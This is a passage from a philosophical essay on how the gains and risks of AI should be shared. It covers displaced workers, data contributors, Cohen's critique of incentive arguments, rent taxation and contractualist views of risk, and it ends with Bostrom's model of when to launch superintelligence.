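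On this account, displaced workers are an easier case than the one philosophers have been debating. They have a sense of justice, they would work if anyone needed them to, and most of them already have. Lister concedes that his view excludes beings wholly incapable of mutual recognition, to whom he thinks we owe humanity and not justice, but losing a job to a machine does not make anyone incapable of it. Disability scholars have long argued that a limitation often lies in the fit between a person and her surroundings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia compares some inequalities in ability to obsolete skills. A translator replaced by a machine still knows French as well as she did before, but other people have changed what her skill is worth.

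The condition of reciprocity is harder to apply to people abroad. Lister argues that everyone has an unconditional duty to help set up just institutions across borders, but that a duty to share wealth equally begins only when institutions give some assurance that others would do the same. The test, he says, is whether poorer countries would share if they were the rich ones, so a rich country can't excuse itself by pointing to other rich countries that keep everything. It seems unfair to ask poorer countries to prove this when they have never been in a position to show it, and a rich country that wanted to delay could always say it was not yet convinced.

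Scanlon's theory does not need to make a person's claims depend on contribution, because the displaced worker has to respect the owner's property whether or not she produces anything. Contribution still matters as one reason among others. If she spent two years teaching a system to do her job in return for a promised share, she has an objection that her neighbour lacks. If she had not done that work, she would lack that objection too, but she could still object to having 30 when she could have had 90.

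### Knowledge that everyone inherited

People who no longer contribute may still have claims based on what they, or people before them, contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh develop this idea by arguing from humanity's shared knowledge, which they call the "global tree of knowledge". They see modern AI as, in many respects, a physical form of the binary logic and algorithms that Leibniz and Boole worked out centuries ago. No company could have produced the mathematics, science and recorded language that modern AI relies on.

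The argument has two versions. In the first, science is a practice spanning many generations, and one of its norms is that people who draw on its shared knowledge should add to it. They usually do so by publishing their results, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think publishing can be too dangerous when a technology has harmful uses, and not enough when the benefits are very large. In those cases, developers should contribute in other ways, such as providing useful services or investing in health and education.

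The second version concerns people alive now. AI depends on schools, power grids, public research, mines and much else, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that everyone who contributes to these, even indirectly, should get something in return. Wages and taxes already repay some of these contributions, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that the repayment is fair, and give rare-earth miners and teachers as examples.

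Nozick's objection to arguments of this kind is that people cannot put you in debt by giving you things you didn't ask for. In his best-known example, your neighbours set up a public-address system and take turns running it for a day each. He thinks you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, even if you have enjoyed listening from your window. An AI company might likewise say that Boole's logic was there for anyone to use, and that the company's use of it has left no less for others.

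Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that developers do not benefit from public knowledge passively, but collect it on an industrial scale and make commercial products from it. This is a good answer to the objection that people owe nothing for benefits they didn't request, since developers sought these benefits out. It is a weaker answer to the objection that using public knowledge doesn't deplete it. A novelist who learned to write from library books also actively used them for profit, yet few people think she owes the world part of her royalties. The difference may be scale, or that the novelist doesn't put other people out of work. If it is the latter, much of what developers owe comes from displacing workers, and their use of shared knowledge explains less of it than the argument suggests.

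Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that developers were born into the practice of science rather than choosing to join it, and that philosophers have long doubted whether anyone may enforce obligations people acquire this way. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on the weaker and more widely accepted claim that fairness requires some return.

Another question is whether everyone really contributes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider farmers, young children and the inhabitants of remote islands as possible exceptions. One solution is to add the premise, held by Thomas Paine in the eighteenth century, that humanity owns natural resources in common, which would entitle everybody to a return on the minerals in the machines. The other is to let everyone benefit, because nobody can trace billions of small contributions and this is the best way to make sure that contributors get their due. This is a sensible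 way to administer the benefits, but it makes the islander's claim depend on other people's, so she would lose it if tracing became easy.

The argument also doesn't settle how large the return should be. In the economy of 100 people, the market raises total income by 1,840 compared with no advanced AI. If we credit a tenth of this gain to the shared stock of knowledge and divide that share equally, each person gets 1.84. If we credit half, each gets 9.2, almost as much as the people abroad gain under global priority. Both figures ignore any output lost through redistribution. Equal division is also disputable. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the philosopher John Broome's principle that stronger claims require more satisfaction than weaker ones. By that principle, some contributors should get more than others.

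### Authors, data subjects and data workers

The people with the most obvious case for a larger share are those whose writing, pictures and conversations were used to train AI. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026), a proposal for cooperatively governed AI, says people should receive fair compensation for the value their data generates, for example through data dividends or cooperative ownership. It also adopts the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon's idea that the just price of a thing depends on the labour it took to produce. These two standards conflict, since a poem that took a year to write may add almost nothing to a language model, while a record of someone's clicks may be quite valuable even though it took them no labour to produce.

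It is hard, even in principle, to divide a model's value among the people whose work it was trained on. If a company trained a model on a million books and then retrained it without one of them, the result would be practically the same, so by this measure each author contributed almost nothing. But the model would be much worse if the company removed all million books, so the authors together contributed a great deal, even though none of them can identify her share. This gives them a reason to negotiate as a group. It also makes the general claim more plausible, because a model could learn most of what it learns from any one text from other texts instead.

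Some writers and artists still have claims that the public does not share. If customers type an illustrator's name into an image generator to get pictures in her style, she can show that the company used her work in particular and that she loses commissions as a result. A writer whose books a company copied illegally has a complaint about the copying, regardless of how much the books contributed to the model.

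Payments so far have addressed the second kind of complaint. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, and the remaining case concerned pirated copies. The settlement therefore compensates authors for how the company obtained their books. It gives them no share of future earnings from the models, and it pays nothing to people who wrote the web pages, forum posts and reference articles that are also used to train models.

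Companies do pay data workers, who label images or filter out abusive material, so these workers' complaint is about the terms. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, through a contractor, took home less than $2 an hour. The report covers one contract and is now several years old, so it doesn't show what data workers typically earn. Unlike the author of an old forum post, a data worker can say exactly what she did and for whom.

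The case for sharing should not rest entirely on people's contributions to training data. If it did, developers could reduce what they owe by training on licensed or machine-generated material, without making displaced workers any better off. A plumber whose words never appeared online has as much reason as a novelist to object to being left with nothing.

### A chance to contribute

Some philosophers think that people have a claim to contribution itself, apart from any share it earns them. Celentano (2023), in *Labor automation for fair cooperation*, argues that the organisation of work shapes people's characters and prospects as deeply as the institutions to which Rawls applied his theory of justice, so justice applies to what people do as well as to what they receive. Unlike advocates of a basic income, who want automation to raise everyone's income, Celentano wants everyone to gain from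 it in their work.

She lists qualities that work should have if people are to pursue their plans in life: security, self-direction, self-development, dignity and recognition. She says any division of labour between people and machines should not obstruct these qualities and should preferably support them. Data labelling fails this test because it is insecure, repetitive and invisible. Ride-hailing gives workers more control over their hours, but it is also insecure, and constant tracking and penalties undermine that control. She gives the example of a hospital where robots take over cleaning, routine night work and tasks that risk infection, leaving nurses more time with patients. People should share any remaining tasks that no one would want, so that nobody's job consists only of these.

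The obvious difficulty is cost, since a hospital that keeps nurses and buys robots may have to compete with one that only buys robots. Celentano answers that people once made the same argument against the eight-hour day. The comparison is partly fair, but the eight-hour day limited work that employers still needed, whereas her ideal may one day require them to keep people they do not need at all.

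She also grants that people can find recognition and self-direction elsewhere, such as in sport or friendship. Her case depends on work still filling much of our lives and on some of it remaining in the future. In *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns instead consider a future in which machines do most paid and unpaid work. They examine five benefits of work: income, developing one's abilities, community, meaning and social contribution. The first four are benefits of work only because we spend so much time at it. A basic income can replace wages, an athlete can pursue excellence even if robots provide the sporting entertainment, and people can find company and purpose in clubs, politics or religion.

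Althorpe and Finneron-Burns define work as activity that meets other people's needs, so people cannot make a social contribution in this sense without work. Playing golf with a depressed friend helps him, but it does not count because society does not depend on it as it depends on raising children. Building houses for fun would not count either if anyone who needed a house could get one from a robot.

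Althorpe and Finneron-Burns nevertheless doubt that this loss is a reason to oppose automation. They argue that contributing matters to people's self-respect now because we all depend on one another's work. If that changed, people might find their worth in other things, and we should be wary of imposing our own values on them. This seems right about people who grow up in such a world, but it does little to answer the objection of a 50-year-old nurse or engineer who has built her life around being useful. Her objection is just as real even if her grandchildren would not share it. If her work is what makes others listen to her, she also loses that influence along with her income, which Althorpe and Finneron-Burns do not consider when weighing the benefits.

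Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect care work to survive. They accept that machines may feed, wash and transport people, but think that children and the elderly also need someone who actually cares about them, and that a machine without emotions cannot meet this need. The practical tasks are hard to separate from the affection, since parents bond with a baby while changing and feeding her. The argument depends on whether people need the carer to have feelings or only to behave attentively, and people may disagree about that. If the argument holds, ending most other work would not by itself change who does the caring, and women do a disproportionate share of it today. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns conclude that everyone should share the burdens of care equally.

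Lister's distinction between being unable and being unwilling to contribute matters when nobody needs a person's labour. She doesn't take advantage of anyone by not working, and she can refuse a job that a machine would do better without failing to reciprocate. She would fail to reciprocate if she refused to do a fair share of the care that only people can give, and this applies equally to owners.

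## How much developers and investors can claim as an incentive

Developers and investors can defend a large share of the gains without claiming to have earned it. They can argue that if they got less, everyone would have less, including the poorest. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An inequality is just when it makes the worst-off people better off.
2. Large rewards lead developers and investors to build more AI, and the worst off gain from the extra output.
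3. The worst off should therefore accept the large rewards.

Egalitarians cannot easily dismiss this argument, because its first premise is close to Rawls's difference principle. But it fails to justify the market in the economy of 100 people. Output is highest under the market, at 3,690, but the people abroad do best under global priority, where output is 3,000. Redistribution up to that point helps them even though it shrinks the economy. The argument works better against moving from global priority to equal shares, which would leave them with 15 instead of 19.5. A defender of incentives can therefore use the table to justify the 300 the owner receives under global priority, but not the 2,000 he receives under the market.

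### Cohen's interpersonal test

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen accepted the difference principle but doubted that it justifies paying talented people extra. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), he discussed the 1988 British budget, which cut the top income tax rate from 60% to 40%. Its defenders said the cut would lead talented people to produce more, which would benefit the poor. Cohen did not dispute this, but he asked whether the argument would still justify the cut if a rich person made it to a poor one.

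Cohen compared the incentive argument with an argument for paying a kidnapper. Children should be with their parents, this child will come home only if her parents pay, and so they should pay. A friend of the family can make this argument in good faith, but the kidnapper cannot use it as a justification, because he is the one who makes the second premise true. Cohen holds that an argument fully justifies a policy only if any member of society could give it to any other, which he calls the interpersonal test. He argues that rich people and kidnappers both treat their own intentions as facts that everyone else has to work around, though he does not consider them morally equivalent.

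Suppose the whole fall in output from 3,690 to 3,000 is the owner's choice. He could run the machines as before, but he prefers not to once global priority cuts his income to 300. If he produced as before, the extra 690 could raise each person abroad from 19.5 to about 28, and he would still have 300, five times as much as any other resident. An economist can tell the people abroad that high taxes reduce output, but the owner would have to tell them that he is the one reducing it. He cannot justify the inequality by saying that his choice makes it necessary, because they are asking him to justify that choice.

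The same reasoning weakens the case for his 300. If output stayed at 3,690 however people divided it, equal shares would give everyone 36.9, nearly twice what the people abroad get under global priority. Equal shares make people poorer in the example only because some of them would respond by producing less.

The owner might answer that he is unable, not just unwilling, to produce as much for less money. Cohen thinks this is rarely true, since people with high salaries could usually afford whatever they need for their work on much less. But the philosopher Samuel Scheffler objected that people cannot summon every motive at will. A runner, for example, may need competition to achieve her fastest times. Cohen conceded that he had not shown how a large society could run on other motives.

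He also makes an exception for high pay that only compensates for gruelling work, because it does not leave the worker better off overall. He allows everyone some room to favour their own interests, though he doubts that this can justify the contrast between luxury and want. He applies the test only to people who argue from incentives alone. An owner who claims a right to whatever his machines earn is making a different argument, which depends on a theory of property.

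### Applying the test to companies

Cohen deliberately left aside the returns on capital and considered only people who produce a lot through skill. In one way, his test is harder for the owner of existing machines to pass than for a surgeon, because the owner gives up very little by leaving the machines on, while a surgeon who works longer hours gives up her evenings.

It is less clear who should answer for a company that has yet to build anything. A manager may say that investors will take their money elsewhere if taxes rise. Cohen noticed that British academics who wanted higher pay similarly warned that "academics will go abroad" when they meant themselves. But the manager may be telling the truth, because the decision is her shareholders', not hers. Some of them are pension savers, who have far better reasons than a billionaire to want a good return.

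Each shareholder can add that his own decision makes no difference. Cohen replies that a member of a large gang of kidnappers could say the same. His reply seems right about responsibility, but it does not settle what a single company should do. A company that accepts low returns while its rivals do not may lose its investors and engineers to them, and the people abroad will gain nothing.

### Whether justice governs private choices

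Cohen distinguishes two readings of the difference principle. On the lax reading, an inequality counts as necessary if the poor would have less without it, given what the rich intend to do. The strict reading ignores those intentions. He imagines a doctor who could get £40,000 a year, although £15,000 would cover what she needs for the job and any special burden it imposes. He asks how she can keep the other £25,000 if she sincerely believes that inequalities are unjust when they harm the badly off.

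Rawls's defenders answer that his principles apply to the basic structure, a society's main political and economic institutions working together, and not to what people choose to do within the rules. Rawls's practical reason for this limit was that nobody can trace how her own salary or bequest, combined with millions of others, will affect the poorest people a generation later. Cohen later replied that if the basic structure matters because it profoundly affects people's lives, private choices matter too, since they can have the same effect.

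Rawls's reason is good when applied to a doctor, but much weaker when applied to someone who receives 54% of all income under the market and can easily work out how output would change if he switched off his machines.

The philosopher Andrew Williams defends the limit on different grounds. He argues that principles of justice must be public, so that people can know what the principles require and see whether others comply. Nobody can see whether the doctor needs £15,000 or £25,000, so a duty to take only what she needs fails this requirement. Paula Casal replies in *Gender, Social Justice and Publicity* that egalitarians could restate their ideals as more precise public rules.

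Such rules are easier to write for investors than for doctors. A company can publish a limit on its investors' returns, and auditors can check that the company keeps to it. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, though it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A cap that high would have cost most investors nothing, but it met Williams's requirement.

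### Freedom to choose one's work

Another reply appeals to freedom of occupation. Lang (2016), in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, discusses Cohen's example of Sarah, who would most like to be a doctor on £50,000 a year. Failing that, she would rather be a gardener on £20,000, the equal wage, than a doctor on the same pay. Patients would gain far more from her medical work than anyone would from her gardening. If society wants both equality and the benefits of her medical work, she has to be a doctor on £20,000, the option she likes least. Critics of Cohen conclude that no society can have equality, efficiency and free choice of work together.

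Cohen answers that Sarah can choose to be a doctor on £20,000 because she thinks it right, and that doing what one thinks right is not a loss of freedom. He notes that nobody complains about the moral ban on murder restricting their career. Lang objects that everyone already accepts the ban on murder, whereas the duty to work for equal pay is in dispute, and the loss of personal freedom it involves can be a reason to reject it. Casal (2013), in *Occupational Choice and the Egalitarian Ethos*, likewise argues that a moral expectation can threaten occupational freedom even if no law enforces it.

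Mackay (2015), in *Incentive Inequalities and Freedom of Occupational Choice*, uses this freedom to answer the interpersonal test. Citizens have a right to choose their work on the basis of many values and preferences, so they can cite that right to justify a wide range of incentive payments to one another. Olson, in *Solving which trilemma?*, suspects that much of this debate is confused, because whether equality, efficiency and free choice of work conflict depends on how one defines them.

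The appeal to freedom of occupation supports an AI researcher's claim to an incentive much better than an AI investor's. A researcher who stays in a job she dislikes gives up a large part of her life to it, while an investor who accepts a lower return can spend his days as he did before. Rawls also left ownership of the means of production off his list of basic liberties.

Enforcement differs in a similar way. Otsuka (2008) explains in *Freedom of occupational choice* that Cohen accepted progressive taxation but rejected forcing people into jobs, because the state would then have to gather and act on intrusive information about which work each person prefers. A tax on investment income doesn't require that information.

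### When others do not comply

Lister applies the same condition of reciprocity to incentives as to other duties of sharing. Even if talent is a matter of luck, he sees no reason for one person to accept less than the market offers while everyone else bargains for as much as they can get.

An example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin seems to count against Lister. A white worker should not use an employer's racism to bargain for higher pay, whatever other white workers do. If that duty is unconditional, perhaps the duty not to exploit scarce talent is too. Lister replies that racist preferences are unjust in themselves, unlike the wish to hear a great musician, and that anyone who profits from them helps keep other people in a lower status. In *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019), he adds that some duties are unconditional because we also owe them to third parties, but the duty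 not to take a market wage is not one of them.

Lister's argument excuses an AI company for keeping its profits when no rival gives anything away, but not for opposing a tax that all its rivals would pay, since the tax would provide the assurance he asks for. He concludes that a fair division has to come from institutions. He and Cohen differ less on this point than they seem to, because Cohen also supported high taxes on the rich. They disagree about owners who respond to such a tax by producing less, though Lister could still criticise those owners if others kept producing as before.

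### Separating costs and risks from rents

People abroad have no good objection to an owner recovering the cost of his machines or being paid for a risk he took. Their complaint is about rent, which in economics means income above the minimum someone would accept to supply something.

Rent is easy to overestimate because the companies that failed are no longer around to count. Suppose ten companies each invest $100 million in AI and nine lose everything. If investors require an average return of 20% to take such risks, the surviving company has to pay back $1.2 billion. If it pays back $3 billion, the rent is $1.8 billion. Someone who looked only at the survivor would see a profit of $2.9 billion and overstate the rent by $1.1 billion.

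This definition takes investors' willingness to invest as given, and Cohen would question part of that willingness. Waiting and risk are real burdens, but they weigh much less on a billionaire who stakes a tenth of his fortune than on a family that stakes its home. If both insist on a 20% return, economists will count none of it as rent. By Cohen's standard, the billionaire would still have to explain why he needs so much.

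A cash-flow tax falls on rent without changing the incentive to invest. At a rate of 50%, the government pays half of every investment when a company makes it and later takes half of what comes back. In the example, investors in the ten companies would put in $500 million instead of $1 billion and receive $1.5 billion instead of $3 billion. They triple their money with or without the tax, and the government gains $1 billion. If the survivor had paid back only $1.2 billion, investors would still have made their 20%.

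The tax works this way only if the government also covers its half of the cost of the nine failures, and if companies cannot hide their profits or move them abroad. The tax also falls on founders' unpaid effort, which they cannot deduct as a cost.

### How much reward innovation has needed

Evidence can show how far output would fall under a given tax, how much of the income from AI is rent, and how many owners would leave. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh likewise treat the question of how to keep people innovating while everyone benefits as empirical. Evidence can also help show whether people are unable to work without large rewards or merely unwilling, but it cannot show whether their unwillingness gives them a claim to the money, which is a moral question.

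The best-known estimate of what innovators keep comes from the economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Using American data for 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total social value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. He reached this figure from a starting share of about 7% and extra profits that shrink by about 20% a year as competitors catch up. If an innovation yields the same benefit every year and we discount the future at 9%, for example, the innovator's share is

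0.07 × 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20) ≈ 0.022.

When the market sets incomes in the economy of 100 people, total income rises by 1,840 and the owner's by 1,900, so everyone else loses 60 between them. At Nordhaus's rate, the owner would gain only about 40. If AI turns out like past innovations, competition will spread most of its benefits without any special tax on owners, although some workers could still lose their jobs. The case for taxing owners is strongest if AI proves different, perhaps because a few companies control scarce hardware or face little competition.

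Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average and leaves out projects that nobody started because the reward was too small, so it does not show that innovators need only that much. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013) that additional research spending by American companies earned a return of about 55% for society and about 21% for the companies themselves. That gap suggests that companies do too little research, and economists often cite it in favour of subsidies. But a government can subsidise research and tax rents at the same time, so it does not follow that companies should keep larger profits on what they have already invented.

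Research on individual inventors suggests a weaker role for top incomes. *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (2019), by Alex Bell and colleagues, used tax records for 1.2 million American inventors and found that the top 1% earned more than 22% of all inventors' income. In its model, cutting top tax rates does little for innovation because the most important inventors would earn plenty anyway, while exposing more children to innovation does much more. These inventors mostly needed time and training, but AI developers also need expensive hardware, so the result is a better guide to researchers' pay than to returns on data centres.

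### Whether owners would leave

Taxes affect where inventors work. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva, 2016) finds that when the share of income inventors keep after tax rises by 1%, the number of top foreign inventors in a country rises by about 1%, but the number of top domestic inventors rises by only about 0.03%. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that cutting the top tax rate from 60% to 40% would increase the number of top foreign inventors by about half and the number of top domestic inventors by roughly 1%. Part of the country's gain would be other countries' loss, so the study is weak evidence that lower taxes produce more innovation worldwide.

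Companies can also move their profits without moving their machines. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimates that multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015. AI companies are well placed to do this because much of their value lies in software and model weights, which a subsidiary anywhere can own on paper.

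Governments have responded with a global minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals. But in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American groups from the rules that let one country top up the tax on profits booked in another. Countries can still act alone by taxing sales to their own residents, wherever the company keeps its machines or patents. A company could then avoid the tax only by giving up its customers in that country. Such a tax would also let governments collect some revenue from AI companies that have no offices in their countries.

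Economists at the International Monetary Fund advised against special taxes on AI in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (2024) because they could slow useful investment. They preferred stronger general taxes on capital income and excess profits. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that if AI displaces human work, taxes on consumption could become a main source of revenue. Consumption taxes are hard to avoid by moving machines, and they don't tax the ordinary return on new investment. Korinek and Lockwood think governments would need to tax AI systems directly if those systems came to absorb a growing share of output.

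If an owner credibly threatens to leave, residents may be wise to offer him a lower tax. Cohen accepts that people can have good reason to take such a deal, but thinks whoever makes it necessary still owes them a justification. In the 1960s, British governments adjusted their policies to placate Swiss bankers, and nobody expected the bankers to justify themselves, because they were foreigners. An owner who asks to be accommodated in the same way, without justifying himself, gives up the claim that he is offering his fellow citizens fair terms.

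## Risks imposed on people who may not share the gains

An owner who pays all his taxes and shares his income generously may still endanger the people he shares it with. In the economy of 100 people, global priority gives each person abroad 19.5 instead of 10. That is a good answer if she objects that she is poor, but not if she objects that the machines might kill her, because the income would not compensate her if they did. The people at risk may also get none of the gains. Under the market, a person abroad would face the same danger as the owner and have an income of 9.

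Objections to risk are hard to weigh because nobody has yet been harmed when the decision is made. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risky policy by each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or by how people fare once the outcome is known (ex post).

### One death in a million

Suppose a policy gives each of a million people $100 and kills one of them at random. Ex ante contractualism discounts each person's possible death by how unlikely it is. Everyone gets $100 for a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and people often take risks of that size for less. On this view, nobody has much of an objection, so the policy is permissible.

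Suppose a policy will kill one person, though nobody knows yet who, and no one would lose more than $100 without it. Under ex post contractualism, the victim's objection counts in full even though she can't be identified in advance. Losing her life is far worse than losing $100, so the policy is wrong on this view.

The standard objection to the ex post view is that it forbids too much. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) discusses the philosopher Johann Frick's case of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and otherwise fails. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, and each would have a stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg. The ex post view therefore requires doctors to give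 the first vaccine, although any parent thinking only of her own child would choose the second.

The ex ante view seems to permit too much. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau imagines 100 labourers about to work in a field that contains one hidden mine. You could remove it, but you would catch pneumonia. The explosion would do ten times as much harm as the pneumonia, but each labourer has only a 1% chance of being the victim, so each one's objection, discounted by that chance, is a tenth as strong as yours. On the ex ante view you may leave the mine in place, even though you know that one of them will be badly injured.

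A rule that forced a few randomly chosen people into dangerous medical experiments could improve everyone's prospects. Frick's "decomposition test" rules this out by requiring each action under a rule to be justifiable to each person at the time of the action. Doctors cannot justify an experiment to an unwilling subject by citing the good odds she had before the draw. Similarly, an AI company that learned its system was about to harm a particular town could not justify the harm by citing the low risk the town had faced a year earlier.

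Aaron James's *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice between the ex post and ex ante views as a dilemma. If contractualists allow ex post objections, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policies create. If they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their view differs from adding up costs and benefits. James prefers the ex ante view. In his example, ambulances may break traffic rules, despite the added danger, because each of us has a good chance of needing one. Because this argument rests on each person's own advantage and not on the total number of deaths, it would fail for anyone the ambulances refused to carry, even if they saved many lives overall.

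### Views between the two

Suikkanen judges principles ex post but lets people object to both the harm they suffered and the risk they faced. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun does not fire, Smith can still object to the risk. In the vaccine case, a child with a paralysed leg can object to the paralysis and to having been certain to suffer it, while a child who dies can object to her death and to having faced a one-in-a-thousand risk of it. If exposure to risk counts heavily enough, the paralysed child has the stronger objection, so doctors may use the vaccine that carries the small risk of death.

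This view can permit the vaccine while forbidding the $100 policy, since it is hard to believe that missing out on $100 for certain is nearly as bad as dying. Many people would agree with both verdicts. But the view seems to count the same paralysis twice, as a harm and as a certain risk of that harm. Suikkanen says that some version of the view will match whatever the right verdicts in such cases are. The view therefore gives little guidance to someone who does not already know how much risk is acceptable.

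In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) asks whose complaints count instead of contrasting prospects with outcomes. He finds that contrast unhelpful because decision-makers do not know the outcome. In a series of cases adapted from Otsuka, a government can avert a disaster either by a method that would cause Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, to lose his leg, or by one that would endanger 40 million Californians.

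In Dust, the Californian method releases dust that is certain to kill the one resident with a particular genetic predisposition, though nobody knows who that is. In Wheel, a truly random roulette wheel selects the victim. Steuwer thinks the government must not release the dust, because the person with the predisposition has a stronger objection than Bob. But he thinks it may spin the wheel, because until then nobody faces more than a one-in-40-million risk. He argues that the "luckless" victim of the wheel has a weaker complaint than the "doomed" victim of the dust because she had a real chance of escaping. Otsuka would spare the Californians in both cases.

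Steuwer also argues that ex post verdicts depend on who decides. Suppose a chemical would save every Californian from losing a finger but give each a one-in-40-million risk of death. If the state decides for everybody, a death is quite likely, and the chemical may be impermissible on the ex post view. If a county of 450,000 people decides for itself, the chance of a death there is only about 1%, so the county may go ahead. Every other county of that size may do the same. A regulator following the ex post view could likewise approve 100 AI products one at a time but have to reject them as a package.

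### What the victims of permitted risks are owed

One group often bears a risk while another gains. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, uses the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people live in such places, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being maimed by falling debris, so about ten of them will be maimed. Ex ante contractualism permits flying because each person's risk is tiny and passengers gain a lot. If compensation were impossible, the theory would permit flying even though Jeb could only lose.

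If compensation is possible, Jeb can reject a rule that leaves it out, because the rule makes his prospects needlessly worse. But it is hard to explain on the ex ante view which kind he should get. Airlines could pay $500,000 to each victim, enough to make up for the injury, or 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk. The two have the same expected value, so someone who cares only about expected value would prefer $1 in advance to the promise of $500,000 if injured. If debris then took off Jeb's arm, the airline could tell him that it had already paid him his dollar. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

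Even if most people dislike risk and would choose the insurance at the same cost, Endörfer argues that they would accept a somewhat larger advance payment instead. If each person required $10, the airlines would pay $100 million in advance instead of an expected $5 million to victims. Spread over 100 million passengers, that is $1 each instead of 5 cents, too small a difference for any passenger to object to strongly. The ex ante view therefore gives people a reason to want insurance but cannot guarantee that victims will have it.

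Defenders of the ex ante view might add that everyone has a duty to help an injured person. If that duty covers only emergency care, Jeb still bears most of his loss. If the help he receives is worth as much to him as the $500,000, the ex post view can permit flying too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

Endörfer prefers the ex post view, which permits flying as long as victims receive enough compensation to offset their injuries. He accepts that compensation does not make every harm permissible. Firing a gun at a stranger's legs is wrong even if the shooter pays for the damage, because the act wrongs her in a way that money does not address. Compensation may also cost too much, and it cannot restore a life. Where deaths are foreseeable, Endörfer would permit an activity if it prevents more deaths than it causes, as ambulances do. Otherwise, he accepts that society may have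 to give up the activity, such as flying over homes.

Yunmeng Cai's *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* (2022) objects that theories of social insurance usually treat risks as given, although many are by-products of the institutions a society has chosen. Cai argues that society must therefore justify these risks and share them fairly, which includes guaranteeing compensation to victims. Endörfer accepts the guarantee but doubts that an ex ante theory, which judges risks before their outcomes are known, can support it. If Cai is right, a translator's risk of losing her income to AI is partly the result of laws that let companies automate as fast as they like, and society owes her insurance against it. Cai's *Risk and justice* (2023) adds that being subjected to risk sets back a person's basic interest in autonomy, which would give even a translator who keeps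 her job grounds to object.

### When everyone may die together

In another of Steuwer's cases, Gas, the government releases a gas that has a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians and otherwise harms nobody. The expected number of deaths is one, as in Wheel, but Gas will almost certainly kill nobody, whereas someone is sure to die in Wheel. Even a person who judges by outcomes finds only 40 million tiny objections to Gas. Ex post contractualists must either add these objections together, which looks like the aggregation they reject, or permit Gas while forbidding Wheel.

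Suppose one AI system gives each of eight billion people a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 in both cases. The ex post view forbids the system that will kill about 8,000 people and may well permit the one that could end humanity. Many people would consider the second system worse, because if it fails no one is left to rebuild or learn from the mistake. Contractualists struggle to account for this judgment, since people who never come to exist have no objections. The living can object that their children would die too and everything they worked for would be lost, but the discount for improbability also applies to that objection.

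When the risk is large, the discount matters less. A 1% chance that AI will kill everyone gives each person 10,000 times the risk of death that the $100 policy does, so they can reasonably ask for far more in return.

### Bostrom's argument for accepting a large risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people alive today might gain enough from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to justify a very large risk. His "person-affecting" analysis counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom is known for his earlier warnings that superintelligence could cause human extinction. He still thinks it could, but he compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence that shares human aims to cure diseases and reverse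 ageing.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

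The limit is so high partly because this model offers only two options, launching now or never. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The delay that gives the longest life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years, by which time the risk is 19%. If it starts at 10%, the model recommends launching at once. It also does so if the risk starts at 50% but falls by only 1% a year, because people would die waiting for very little extra safety.

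Further refinements change the delay but seldom make it very long. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the nine-year delay grows to about 11 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to about seven. Giving less weight to each additional year of a long life makes waiting more attractive. An effective treatment for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence could justify waiting for decades.

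Bostrom also separates the time it takes to build a system from any pause before its full release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it directly and use it to help them. In his view, the best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for a few months to a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, the length of the pause should depend on their results. He says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

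### The objections of the old and the young

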